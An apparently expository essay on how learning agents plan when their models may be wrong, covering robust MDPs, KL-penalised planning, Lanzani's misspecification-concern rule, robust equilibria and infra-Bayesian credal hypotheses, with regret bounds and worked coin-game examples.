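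Bervoets and colleagues suggest using the slow rule as a test of the class. If the models all make different predictions and one of them is true, the slow learner's belief converges to it. A belief that stays spread over several models is therefore a sign that the class is wrong. They don't specify how long to wait or how much spread to allow.

The test can detect that no model is true, but it can also miss this. If the coin is fair and the models are 0.6 and 0.9, the closest mixture puts all its weight on 0.6, and the agent gets no warning. The overconfident worker wouldn't get one either, because at its usual effort a return of 0.618 already predicts its output perfectly.

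## Does it help to plan for the worst environment near the model?

An agent that suspects all its hypotheses are wrong, but has no better ones, can keep its model and act more cautiously. In *robust planning*, it chooses the policy that does best in the worst environment near the model. One version considers every environment within a fixed KL divergence of the model, a set called a *KL ball*. Another considers all environments but adds λ to the reward for each nat of divergence, so a distant environment matters only if it is very bad. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took this second version from control theory in 2001.

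### The penalised worst case

Let Q be the model's distribution of outcomes under some policy, and u the reward. The policy's robust value is the smallest that E_D u + λ · KL(D ‖ Q) can be for any distribution D. To find it, let Z = E_Q[exp(−u/λ)], and let D* be the distribution that gives each outcome x the probability Q(x) · exp(−u(x)/λ) / Z. Writing out the logarithms gives

E_D u + λ · KL(D ‖ Q) = λ · KL(D ‖ D*) − λ ln Z

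Only the first term on the right depends on D, and it is zero when D = D*. The robust value is therefore

W = −λ ln E_Q[exp(−u/λ)]

The true distribution P is one of the candidates for D, so it can't do worse than the minimum. This gives a guarantee:

E_P u ≥ W − λ · KL(P ‖ Q)

If the model gives a bet even chances of paying 1 or 0, and λ = 1, the bet's robust value is −ln[(1 + e⁻¹)/2], or about 0.380, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. The worst case D* gives the bet a 0.269 chance of paying 1, with a penalty of 0.111. If the true chance is 0.4, the true distribution diverges from the model by 0.020 nats, and the bound guarantees an average payoff of at least about 0.360, compared with the actual average of 0.4.

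The robust value approaches the ordinary expected reward as λ grows, and the worst reward that the model considers possible as λ shrinks to zero. In between, it is roughly the expected reward minus 1/(2λ) times the variance. A risk-averse agent that trusts its model and has exponential utility would rank policies exactly the same way.

The penalty and the ball are closely related. The worst expected reward in a ball of radius ρ is the largest value of W − λρ over all λ. For the even bet and a radius of 0.020, the best λ is about 2.47, and the result is 0.4, which is exact. The guarantee also contains the earlier bound from Pinsker's inequality. If the reward has a range of R, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma implies that W is at least E_Q u − R²/(8λ). Choosing the best λ then gives

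E_P u ≥ E_Q u − R · √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 )

The guarantee uses the on-path divergence, so it only gives a lower bound on the agent's own reward and doesn't bound regret.

### Robust planning over many steps

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities after action a in state s lie in some set U(s, a), such as a KL ball around the model's. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to plan in this setting by solving

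V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) }

This is the usual equation for the best policy, with the worst case taken at each step. For a KL ball, finding the inner minimum requires searching over only one number, λ.

The equation relies on *rectangularity*, which means the worst case in one state, after one action, doesn't restrict the worst case anywhere else. A weaker form lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but still treats the states separately. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that in general a fixed-point equation of this sort works only for these two kinds of set. When another kind does work, some rectangular set gives the same values for every policy, so the agent gains nothing from the more complicated set.

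Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. Suppose the agent bets on heads in one state and on tails in the next, and each winning bet pays 1. Both states use the same coin, whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The two bets together earn 1 on average whatever that probability is. But a rectangular set allows the probability to be 0.4 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, so the agent values the pair at 0.8 and would rather have a sure 0.9.

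The effect grows with the number of states. Suppose a journey has ten stages, each with a 0.99 probability of success under the model, and the agent earns 1 if all of them succeed. The journey's expected value under the model is 0.904. If any stage's probability could be as low as 0.9, the rectangular worst case, in which all ten are that low, is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. If at most one stage could be that bad, the worst case is 0.822. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers a set of this second kind under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". To plan one state at a time with such a set, the agent must also track how many bad stages have already occurred.

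### An axiomatic case for the penalty

Why should a rational agent plan like this? Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a more general version from axioms about choice. Their agent has a set of *structured models*, which it has substantive reasons to take seriously, but fears that none is correct. It evaluates an option f by

min over D of { E_D u(f) + min over Q of c(D, Q) }

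where Q ranges over the structured models and c is some measure of distance. All the other distributions D have no scientific motivation and serve only as a "protective belt" around the models. If c is λ times the KL divergence, the formula gives the lowest robust value under any of the structured models. For the coin agent with biases of 0.3 and 0.6 and λ = 1, a stake has robust values of 0.210 and 0.477, so the agent values it at 0.210.

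With an infinite λ, the agent still judges an action by its lowest expected reward under any of its models, which is 0.3 here. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent neutral to misspecification. It doesn't know which model is right, so it plans for the worst one, but it acts as if one of them is right.

The derivation uses two rankings of the options. The first contains only the comparisons that the agent can justify, which are those where the robust values under all the models agree. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the agent has to choose something, so the second ranking covers every pair. Two axioms connect the rankings, as Formenti (2026) explains in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. The first axiom is that the agent follows the first ranking wherever it applies. The second is that when the agent can't justify preferring an uncertain option to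 a sure one, it takes the sure one. The second axiom is why the agent uses the minimum of the robust values over the models. Without it, the agent could combine them in other ways, such as a weighted average.

A skeptic will probably object that the criterion gives up *independence*, an axiom that expected reward satisfies. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that even a weaker axiom, which requires this only when the third option is a sure thing, would force the agent to be neutral to misspecification. For example, with λ = 1, the agent prefers a sure 0.4 to the even bet. If we shrink both to a tenth of their size by mixing them with a sure zero, the agent prefers the bet, which has a robust value of 0.049, to the sure reward of 0.04. It seems reasonable for an agent that fears its model is wrong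 to care less about this when little is at stake, but its choices then depend on how we divide up its decisions.

The axioms don't show that such an agent earns more reward. They also take the set of models as given and don't specify how large λ should be.

### Setting the penalty by a test

Suppose the coin agent has settled on the 0.6 model and can keep 0.55 or stake it. It stakes only if λ is above about 2.45. At that value, the worst-case coin is almost exactly fair. One way to choose λ, which Anderson, Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2003, is to calculate how often a statistical test would fail to tell the model from the worst case. With 100 tosses, the best test between a fair coin and the 0.6 coin errs about 16 per cent of the time. An agent that wants protection against coins this hard to tell from the model should set λ near 2.45.

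After 1,000 tosses the test errs less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the same standard allows a larger λ. But the increase depends on how much data the agent has, not on what the data show. If the coin is fair, the agent becomes less cautious while its observations are refuting its model.

### Concern that depends on how well the models fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes λ depend on the fit. The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule and values each action by the weighted average of its robust values. It also compares its best model with the best distribution in a wider set, which includes the truth, and computes how much log-likelihood its model loses per round. Its penalty is

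λ = c / (average log-likelihood lost per round)

for some constant c. (Lanzani's own λ is the inverse of this one.) In the long run, the loss per round approaches the on-path divergence of the closest model. A model that fits well therefore gets a high λ, and the agent trusts it more.

In the coin game with one coin and c = 0.01, if the coin's bias is 0.6, the loss per round goes to zero, so λ grows without limit and the agent stakes, which is the best choice. If the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.0204, so λ settles at 0.49 and the agent keeps its 0.55, which is also the best choice.

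The original dealer, who tosses a 0.3 coin when the agent stakes and a 0.6 coin when it keeps, is a harder case. While the agent keeps, the 0.6 model fits perfectly, so the agent's concern fades until staking looks attractive. Each stake then worsens the model's fit by 0.184 nats on average, which makes the agent cautious again. If the share of rounds in which the agent stakes converges, it must converge to about 2.2 per cent, the value at which λ is 2.45.

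| Agent | One coin, bias 0.6 | One fair coin | Dealer's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fixed λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Adjusts λ, c = 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.544 |
| Best policy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

*Long-run average reward per round.*

In two of the three games, the Bayesian earns less than the 0.55 it could have guaranteed, while the agent with a fixed penalty never learns that the 0.6 coin is worth betting on. Lanzani requires a rule for adjusting λ to avoid both failings. The rule is *safe* if its long-run average reward is at least what the best action guarantees against every possible outcome, minus a small ε. It must also do at least nearly as well as a self-confirming equilibrium when some model in the class is close enough to the truth after every action.

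Lanzani proves that for any decision problem and any ε, some c makes the rule meet both requirements. In some problems, every rule whose concern shrinks faster or slower than the average log-likelihood loss by more than a constant factor fails at least one of them.

The same distinction determines where a misspecified agent can settle. Suppose it ends up repeating one action, and no model in its class fits the results exactly:

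- If it forgives too much, the action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as for a Bayesian with no concern at all.
- If it forgives too little, for instance because it divides the total loss by √t instead of t, it ends up preparing for the worst outcome that its models don't rule out.
- With Lanzani's rule, the action has the highest robust value under the closest models, with λ equal to c divided by their divergence.

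The constant c still has to suit the problem. If c is above about 0.05, the agent stakes on the fair coin, so the rule isn't safe. If c is 0.001, the agent refuses to stake on a coin with a bias of 0.57, although its 0.6 model is nearly right, and loses 0.02 a round. An agent that doesn't know the truth can't tell which of these mistakes it will face. The theorems also cover only agents that maximise the current round's reward. A forward-looking agent that used this criterion could make plans that it would later want to abandon.

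### When caution reduces a bias, and when it adds to one

Lanzani applies the rule to a taxpayer who mistakes the average tax rate for the marginal rate and works too hard. Suppose the taxpayer can earn 1 at no cost or 2 at a cost of 0.4, with average tax rates of ¼ and ½ respectively. Earning 1 is better, because it leaves 0.75 rather than 0.6. But a taxpayer who earns 2 and thinks the rate is always ½ expects earning 1 to leave only 0.5, and so keeps earning 2.

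Now suppose the tax rate also varies at random with a variance of 1, while the taxpayer's model has a variance of 2. The divergence is 0.097 nats. With c = 0.5, the robust value of the high income falls to −0.17 and that of the low income to 0.31, because a random rate matters more on a larger income. The taxpayer switches to earning 1, and stays there. (Lanzani's footnote uses c = 10, but by the paper's own definition this concern is too weak to change the choice, which requires a c below about 2.9.)

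The taxpayer is cautious here only because it has the wrong variance; its mistake about the shape of the tax would not make it cautious by itself. If its variance were right, its model would fit the data at each income perfectly, so its concern would disappear and it would keep working too hard.

Lanzani also describes a buyer who bids for goods of unknown quality and doesn't realise that sellers ask more for better ones. Even without caution, the buyer bids too little, because it doesn't expect a higher bid to attract better goods. Its model fits badly because prices and quality turn out to be correlated, and this makes the buyer more cautious. The caution increases the bias by making a bid of zero more attractive, since that bid has a certain payoff.

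Lanzani's example of a central bank produces cycles like those in the dealer's game. The bank doesn't realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the bank's model fits well, so the bank gains confidence in it and becomes aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to a conservative policy. Lanzani relates this to historical cycles in monetary policy, though the example shows only that concern about misspecification could produce them.

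### Games between players who doubt their models

Formenti extends self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs agree with everything they observe, to players with this kind of doubt. Each player has a set of conjectures about what the others do. Every conjecture must exactly predict the feedback the player receives, and the player's action must be optimal under a robust criterion. This excludes models that visibly fail to fit the feedback, which Berk-Nash equilibrium allows. It also differs from Lanzani's rule, because these players still worry about misspecification even when their conjectures fit perfectly.

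With ordinary players, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, since correct beliefs can't conflict with the evidence. Formenti shows that this can fail when players doubt their models. In the example, player 1 chooses between H, which gives 1 if player 2 chooses L and 0 otherwise, and T, which always gives ½. Player 2 wants to choose L against H and R against T. In one Nash equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions half the time. Formenti measures distance by the squared difference in the probability of L. H then has a robust value of ¼ and T has ½, so player 1 won't choose H, even with correct beliefs about player 2.

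Formenti therefore defines a *robust Nash equilibrium*, in which each action a player uses has the highest robust value given correct conjectures. Such equilibria exist for any continuous measure of distance and for the KL penalty. With λ = 1, H is the even bet worth 0.380 when player 2 mixes equally. To make player 1 indifferent, player 2 has to choose L about 62 per cent of the time, while player 1 still mixes equally.

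More informative feedback can only reduce the number of self-confirming outcomes. More aversion to uncertainty doesn't always increase that number, although it does in an earlier theory where players assume that one of their conjectures is right but don't know which. Formenti doesn't model how players would reach these equilibria, so we don't know which ones they would reach by learning.

### Errors that caution doesn't correct

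Robust planning changes an agent's choice only if it lowers the value of some actions more than others. For the overconfident worker, whose output has normal noise with a variance of 1, it subtracts the same amount, 1/(2λ), from the expected payoff of every effort, so the worker still chooses 0.618 whatever λ is. Lanzani's rule doesn't help either, because the worker's model fits perfectly at that effort.

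Robust planning can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. In the colour game, model A already undervalues action 1, and robust planning lowers that estimate further. Even an agent with model B, which has the rewards right, would value action 1 at 0.477 with λ = 1 and choose the guaranteed 0.5 instead. Robust planning makes no allowance for an action being better than the model predicts.

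With a KL ball, the agent also has no guarantee if the truth lies outside the ball. With a penalty, the guarantee falls by λ for each additional nat of divergence between the truth and the model. But neither version protects against outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. If the model is a two-headed coin, the robust value of a stake on heads is 1 for any λ, even if the real coin can land tails.

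The agent could avoid this by never giving any outcome a probability of zero. If it gives tails a probability of 0.01 and the coin is fair, the divergence is 1.61 nats, and with λ = 0.2 the guarantee is 0.496, close to the true value of 0.5. But the agent doesn't know the divergence, so it can't subtract it and has to choose by the robust value alone. That value is 0.819, so the agent still turns down a sure 0.55 to stake.

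## Can a hypothesis describe the environment only in part?

An ordinary model assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Robust planning allows for errors in the model, but still starts from a complete one. In Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose the coin agent knows that heads has a probability of 0.6 on even-numbered rounds, and knows nothing about odd-numbered rounds. In the odd rounds, the dealer might toss a fair coin, follow a fixed list, or choose each result after watching the agent's earlier bets. The agent's hypothesis is the set of all distributions over histories in which every even-numbered toss lands heads with probability 0.6, whatever came before. This is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of distributions, so it contains every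 mixture of its members. The true environment can belong to this set even if the agent has never described it exactly. On AXRP, Kosoy gives a similar example with a sequence of bits, and notes that the bits the hypothesis does not describe may even be uncomputable.

A Bayesian must make definite predictions about the odd rounds, because averaging over the credal set gives a single distribution. Suppose it assumes that the odd tosses have a constant bias, with a uniform prior, and stakes whenever its estimated probability of heads exceeds 0.55. A dealer who knows this can show tails whenever the agent is about to stake and heads whenever it is about to keep. The estimate then stays near 0.55, and the agent stakes on 45 per cent of odd rounds and loses every time. It averages about 0.30 on odd rounds, where always keeping would earn 0.55.

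### Lower expectation

The *lower expectation* of a reward f under a credal set Ψ is its smallest expected value under any member:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The *maximin rule* chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. In the example, a stake has a lower expectation of 0.6 on even rounds and 0 on odd ones. The agent therefore stakes on even rounds and keeps on odd ones, which guarantees it an average of 0.575.

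An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several such hypotheses, with a prior weight on each. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses:

value = Σ w(Ψ) · E_Ψ[f]

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis about even rounds and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the dealer can do anything on any round. A stake on an even round is then worth 0.54, so the agent declines it. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the stake is worth 0.57, so the agent takes it. A hypothesis under which the agent gets nothing no matter what it does adds zero to the value of every policy, so disasters the agent can't avoid don't affect its choice.

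Lower expectations don't add up as ordinary ones do. On an odd round, a bet on heads and a bet on tails each have a lower expectation of 0, but combining half of each bet guarantees 0.5. Kosoy explains that one can define beliefs directly as rules for taking expectations. Ordinary probability allows only linear rules, while infra-Bayesianism allows any concave rule that never gives a larger reward a smaller value.

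### Updating a set of distributions

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member. But the agent may then abandon its own plan. Suppose a light shows red or green. After red, the agent can keep 0.55 or stake it on heads. After green, it has no choice to make. Its credal set consists of two distributions, A and B, and their mixtures:

| | Chance of red | Chance of heads after red | Reward after green | Value of a plan to stake | Value of a plan to keep |
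|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Before the light comes on, the lower expectation is 0.64 for a plan to stake and 0.44 for a plan to keep, so the agent plans to stake. The light then shows red. If the agent updates A and B separately, the lower expectation is 0.3 for staking and 0.55 for keeping, so the agent keeps.

These updates lose two pieces of information. Red was more likely under B than under A, and A would have paid well after green, so the agent had less need to protect itself against A. Infra-Bayesianism keeps both by replacing each distribution with an *affine measure*, which consists of a distribution μ, a scale s and an offset b, and gives a reward f the value

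s · E_μ[f] + b

Each distribution μ starts with s = 1 and b = 0. When the agent makes an observation, it multiplies s by the observation's probability under μ. It also adds to b the reward it expected under μ from the branches that didn't happen, weighted by their probability.

After red, A has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while B has a scale of 0.8 and no offset. Staking is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 under A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under B. Keeping is worth 0.775 under A and 0.44 under B. These values match the table, so the agent sticks to its plan. The last step is to rescale the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Dividing by 0.8 does this, and gives lower expectations of 0.8 for staking and 0.55 for keeping.

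Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the reward function and the agent's plan for the other branches. With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value, so the agent chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would.

The agent acts partly for the sake of a branch that it knows didn't happen. Kosoy considers this an advantage and illustrates it with a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $1 million if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950, but an agent that considers only the branch it is in refuses to pay. Anyone who thinks refusing is rational has a reason to reject the update too.

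### What the agent is sure to earn

The guarantee concerns an agent that has to learn which of its hypotheses it can rely on. In the setting of Appel and Kosoy, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set of observations to each action. Let f^M(a) be the lower expectation of the reward from action a. An environment satisfies M if the distribution of the next observation always lies in M's set for the chosen action. The environment may change over time and react to everything the agent has done. The regret for M over T rounds is

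max over environments that satisfy M of { T · max over a of f^M(a) − expected total reward }

Suppose an algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most R for every hypothesis in the class. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the algorithm's expected total reward is at least T times that hypothesis's worst-case value, minus R. When the environment satisfies several hypotheses, the one with the highest worst-case value gives the strongest guarantee.

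For example, give the coin agent two hypotheses: that every toss has a bias of 0.6, and that every toss has some bias between 0.3 and 0.6. If the coin's bias is 0.6, both are true, and the agent earns at least 0.6 a round in the long run. If the coin is fair, or in the original dealer's game, only the second is true, and the agent earns at least 0.55. In all three games, this matches what the best policy earns. Lanzani's rule for adjusting caution fell slightly short of that in the dealer's game. However, an agent with no hypotheses could do equally well by averaging the results of each action and experimenting less and less often. Credal hypotheses are more useful when there are too many actions or states to try each one.

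This standard is weaker than regret against the best policy for the true environment. Suppose the odd tosses in the first example always land heads. The best policy stakes every round and earns 0.8 on average, but the hypothesis about even rounds guarantees only 0.575. If the class also contains the hypothesis that even tosses have a 0.6 chance of heads and odd tosses at least 0.9, the guarantee rises to 0.75. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker standard because matching the best action in hindsight can be hopeless. They cite a family of problems in which this stronger regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If every hypothesis has only one distribution per action, their standard is the same as ordinary regret.

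### A decision-estimation coefficient for sets

Foster and colleagues' decision-estimation coefficient compares the regret of the agent's actions with what it can learn from them. Appel and Kosoy adapt it to credal hypotheses. Let M̂ be the agent's current prediction and p a distribution over actions. For a penalty λ, their version is

dec(λ) = min over p, max over M, of { max f^M − E[f^M̂(a)] − λ · E[H²(M̂(a) → M(a))] }

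where the expectations are over actions drawn from p.

They had to change the distance, because a vague hypothesis can be true without resembling the prediction. The distance from one set to another is now

H(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of H(μ, ν)

which is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. The distance from a fair coin to the set of biases between 0.3 and 0.6 is zero, but in the other direction it is 0.145, the distance from 0.3 to 0.5.

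The regret term changed as well. M gives only a worst case for the agent's actions, and the true environment may be kinder, so Appel and Kosoy use the reward that M̂ predicts. Finally, they replaced a strict cutoff. The version they started from considers only models within a distance ε of the prediction, and they could prove nothing about credal hypotheses beyond it. In their *fuzzy* coefficient, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half its regret. For any prediction, it equals

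dec_ε = min over λ > 0 of { max(dec(λ), 0) + λε² }

They then prove that

regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

where dec_ε is for the least favourable prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, β limits the total squared distance from the predictions to any true hypothesis, and α limits the total amount by which the predictions overestimate the reward.

In ordinary learning, a small β makes α small too, but not when a hypothesis describes the environment only in part. Suppose an action's average reward is 0.8, a true hypothesis is that the average is at least 0.7, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the distance is zero, but the agent overestimates the average reward by 0.1 every time.

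Appel and Kosoy control both errors by building the predictions from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Both errors stay limited because a bettor that kept profiting would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible. With 100 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ of one in a million, β is about 19 and α is about 6,900, which is 0.007 per round.

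If dec_ε shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only logarithmically, regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. If dec_ε shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^¾, while the lower bound for any algorithm is about T^½, so the bounds don't give the exact rate. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any c < 1.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret over T episodes is at most H√(S³AT). An earlier bound grew like T^⅔. After adjusting for the different reward scales, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds S⁷A, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states and two actions, that threshold is 20 million episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient,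 and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents what it calls the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of its set of affine measures, which is enough because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and updating creates no new corners. As a check, the researchers gave it a single affine measure and the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

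In the next task, the probability of reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that both probabilities were at particular extremes of their ranges, and some of these agents choose arm 1. Always choosing arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 a round relative to the better arm, while always choosing arm 2 can lose at most 0.3. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is over priors that the researchers picked to illustrate the danger.

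In the third task, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either "safe", with only these rewards, or "risky", where the first arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no prior over whether the world is safe or risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to the risky world, and either take the action that looks best or use Thompson sampling.

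| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
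| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. In that case, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward avoids that arm whenever it assigns the risky world a probability above 0.04. So the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is over a Bayesian agent that badly underestimates the risk. Every agent's hypothesis class includes both kinds of world, so the experiment tests bad priors rather than misspecification. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent still chose the worse arm almost every time.

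The last task is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that contains $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box earns 10q dollars on average and taking both earns 10(1 − q) + 1, so taking one is better when q is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities to guard against. Any agent that used this information to calculate each policy's reward would choose the same way. According to the paper, an agent following causal decision theory would take both boxes because it treats their contents as fixed, while one following evidential decision theory would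 take only the opaque box.

Kosoy describes a more general way to handle such problems when the agent doesn't know the predictor's rule. The hypothesis allows any prediction, but gives the agent infinite reward if its action proves the prediction wrong. A wrong prediction is then never the worst case. With a perfect predictor, taking one box has a worst case of 10 and taking both has a worst case of 1, so the agent takes one. This fails if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1 when it sees the second box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both and leaves the second box empty, the agent never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy therefore requires that nothing depend on what the agent would do in a situation with zero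 probability, a condition she calls *pseudo-causality*.

So the experiments support the title only in a narrow sense. The agent does better in the worst case than Bayesians with badly chosen priors, but a cautious Bayesian does as well in the bandit problems. According to the paper, the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Foolish behaviour that the guarantee allows

A low-regret agent can still behave foolishly when the environment is better than the worst case its hypotheses allow. Suppose each round pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The agent can't influence the coin, but it can throw away 1 in any round. Each of its hypotheses gives a single range for the probability of heads that applies to every toss. The agent's policy is to throw away 1 every round until the tosses stop alternating between heads and tails, and never again after that.

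This policy has low regret under every hypothesis. If the range excludes 0 or 1 as the probability of heads, the alternation soon breaks. If the range includes both, the worst case is endless tails, which yields no reward under any policy, and the agent does better than that with an alternating coin, where it gets 4 a round. But if the coin does alternate, the agent forever gets 1 a round less than it could, and the guarantee allows this. Credal sets haven't helped here, since an ordinary learner that considers only constant biases can have the same flaw.

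They do help if the class includes the right regularity. The hypothesis that every second toss lands heads guarantees 5 a round, so the policy that earns 4 now has high regret. A hypothesis can even do this without describing the whole pattern. Suppose heads comes up exactly on the rounds whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. This pays about 3.92 a round. No finite-state model generates the sequence, but the simple credal hypothesis that every multiple of 4 or 9 is heads guarantees 3.33. Low regret therefore rules out throwing away 1 every round, which would leave the agent with 2.92. The agent could still throw away 1 every second round, because that leaves 3.42, which is above the guarantee.

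Similarly, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns can touch the stove and still earn more than its hypotheses guarantee, if enough unexplained good things happen elsewhere. One could account for these good events by adding hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average, but this requires choosing a period for the average. Averaging over any fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypotheses depend on its discount factor, but the definition of learning requires them to stay the same as the agent becomes more patient.

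There are two replies to this objection. The first is that natural algorithms wouldn't behave this way. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its best policy touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommends it. This is reasonable, but a low regret bound alone doesn't imply that an algorithm works like this. The second reply is that an agent with a rich enough hypothesis class can never be certain that touching the stove is useless, since it might have some benefit elsewhere. Any agent that keeps learning may have to touch it now and then. This justifies occasional experiments, but not giving up reward forever.

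Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. Suppose that under one hypothesis, action A leads to permanent reward and action B to none, while under another the reverse is true. Then no policy has low regret under both hypotheses. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that each round or episode starts afresh, or that the agent can always recover.

### When no useful hypothesis is true

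An infra-Bayesian agent can always include the hypothesis that anything may happen. The true environment always satisfies this hypothesis, so in a literal sense the class is never misspecified. But the hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could earn against the worst possible environment, which is 0.55 a round in the coin game, where the agent can refuse to bet, and nothing in the game with the alternating coin. The agent can therefore still lack a suitable hypothesis, because it now needs one that is both true and informative.

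A correct partial description is easier to find than a complete one, especially when the agent's models are nearly right. As part of their method for infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy enlarge each hypothesis to include every distribution within a small Hellinger distance. If the coin agent enlarges its 0.6 model just enough to include a fair coin, the lowest expected value of a stake is 0.5, so the agent keeps its 0.55. As with a KL ball, though, the agent has to choose the size of the set and has no guarantee if the truth lies outside it. Kosoy's more general definition of beliefs also covers rules whose protection weakens gradually. These include the robust value with a KL penalty, because it is concave and never falls when the reward rises.

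Credal hypotheses also let two agents learn about each other when neither can model the other exactly. On AXRP, Kosoy noted that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the worst-case guarantee is already the best a player can secure. In matching pennies, this means winning half the rounds on average. In other games the guarantee may be low, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where it is only 1, the payoff when both defect. Kosoy expected that infra-Bayesian players would also come to use only strategies that are rational under some belief about the others, but said this still had to be proved.

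How detailed the hypotheses must be remains unknown. An agent with limited computing power needs a class that is small enough to use but still accounts for most of the good outcomes it will meet. Otherwise, the guarantee will be far below what the agent could earn. Appel and Kosoy's bounds give a limit on how much an agent loses while learning a given class. They don't show that any class is both small enough for such an agent to use and informative enough about the physical world.
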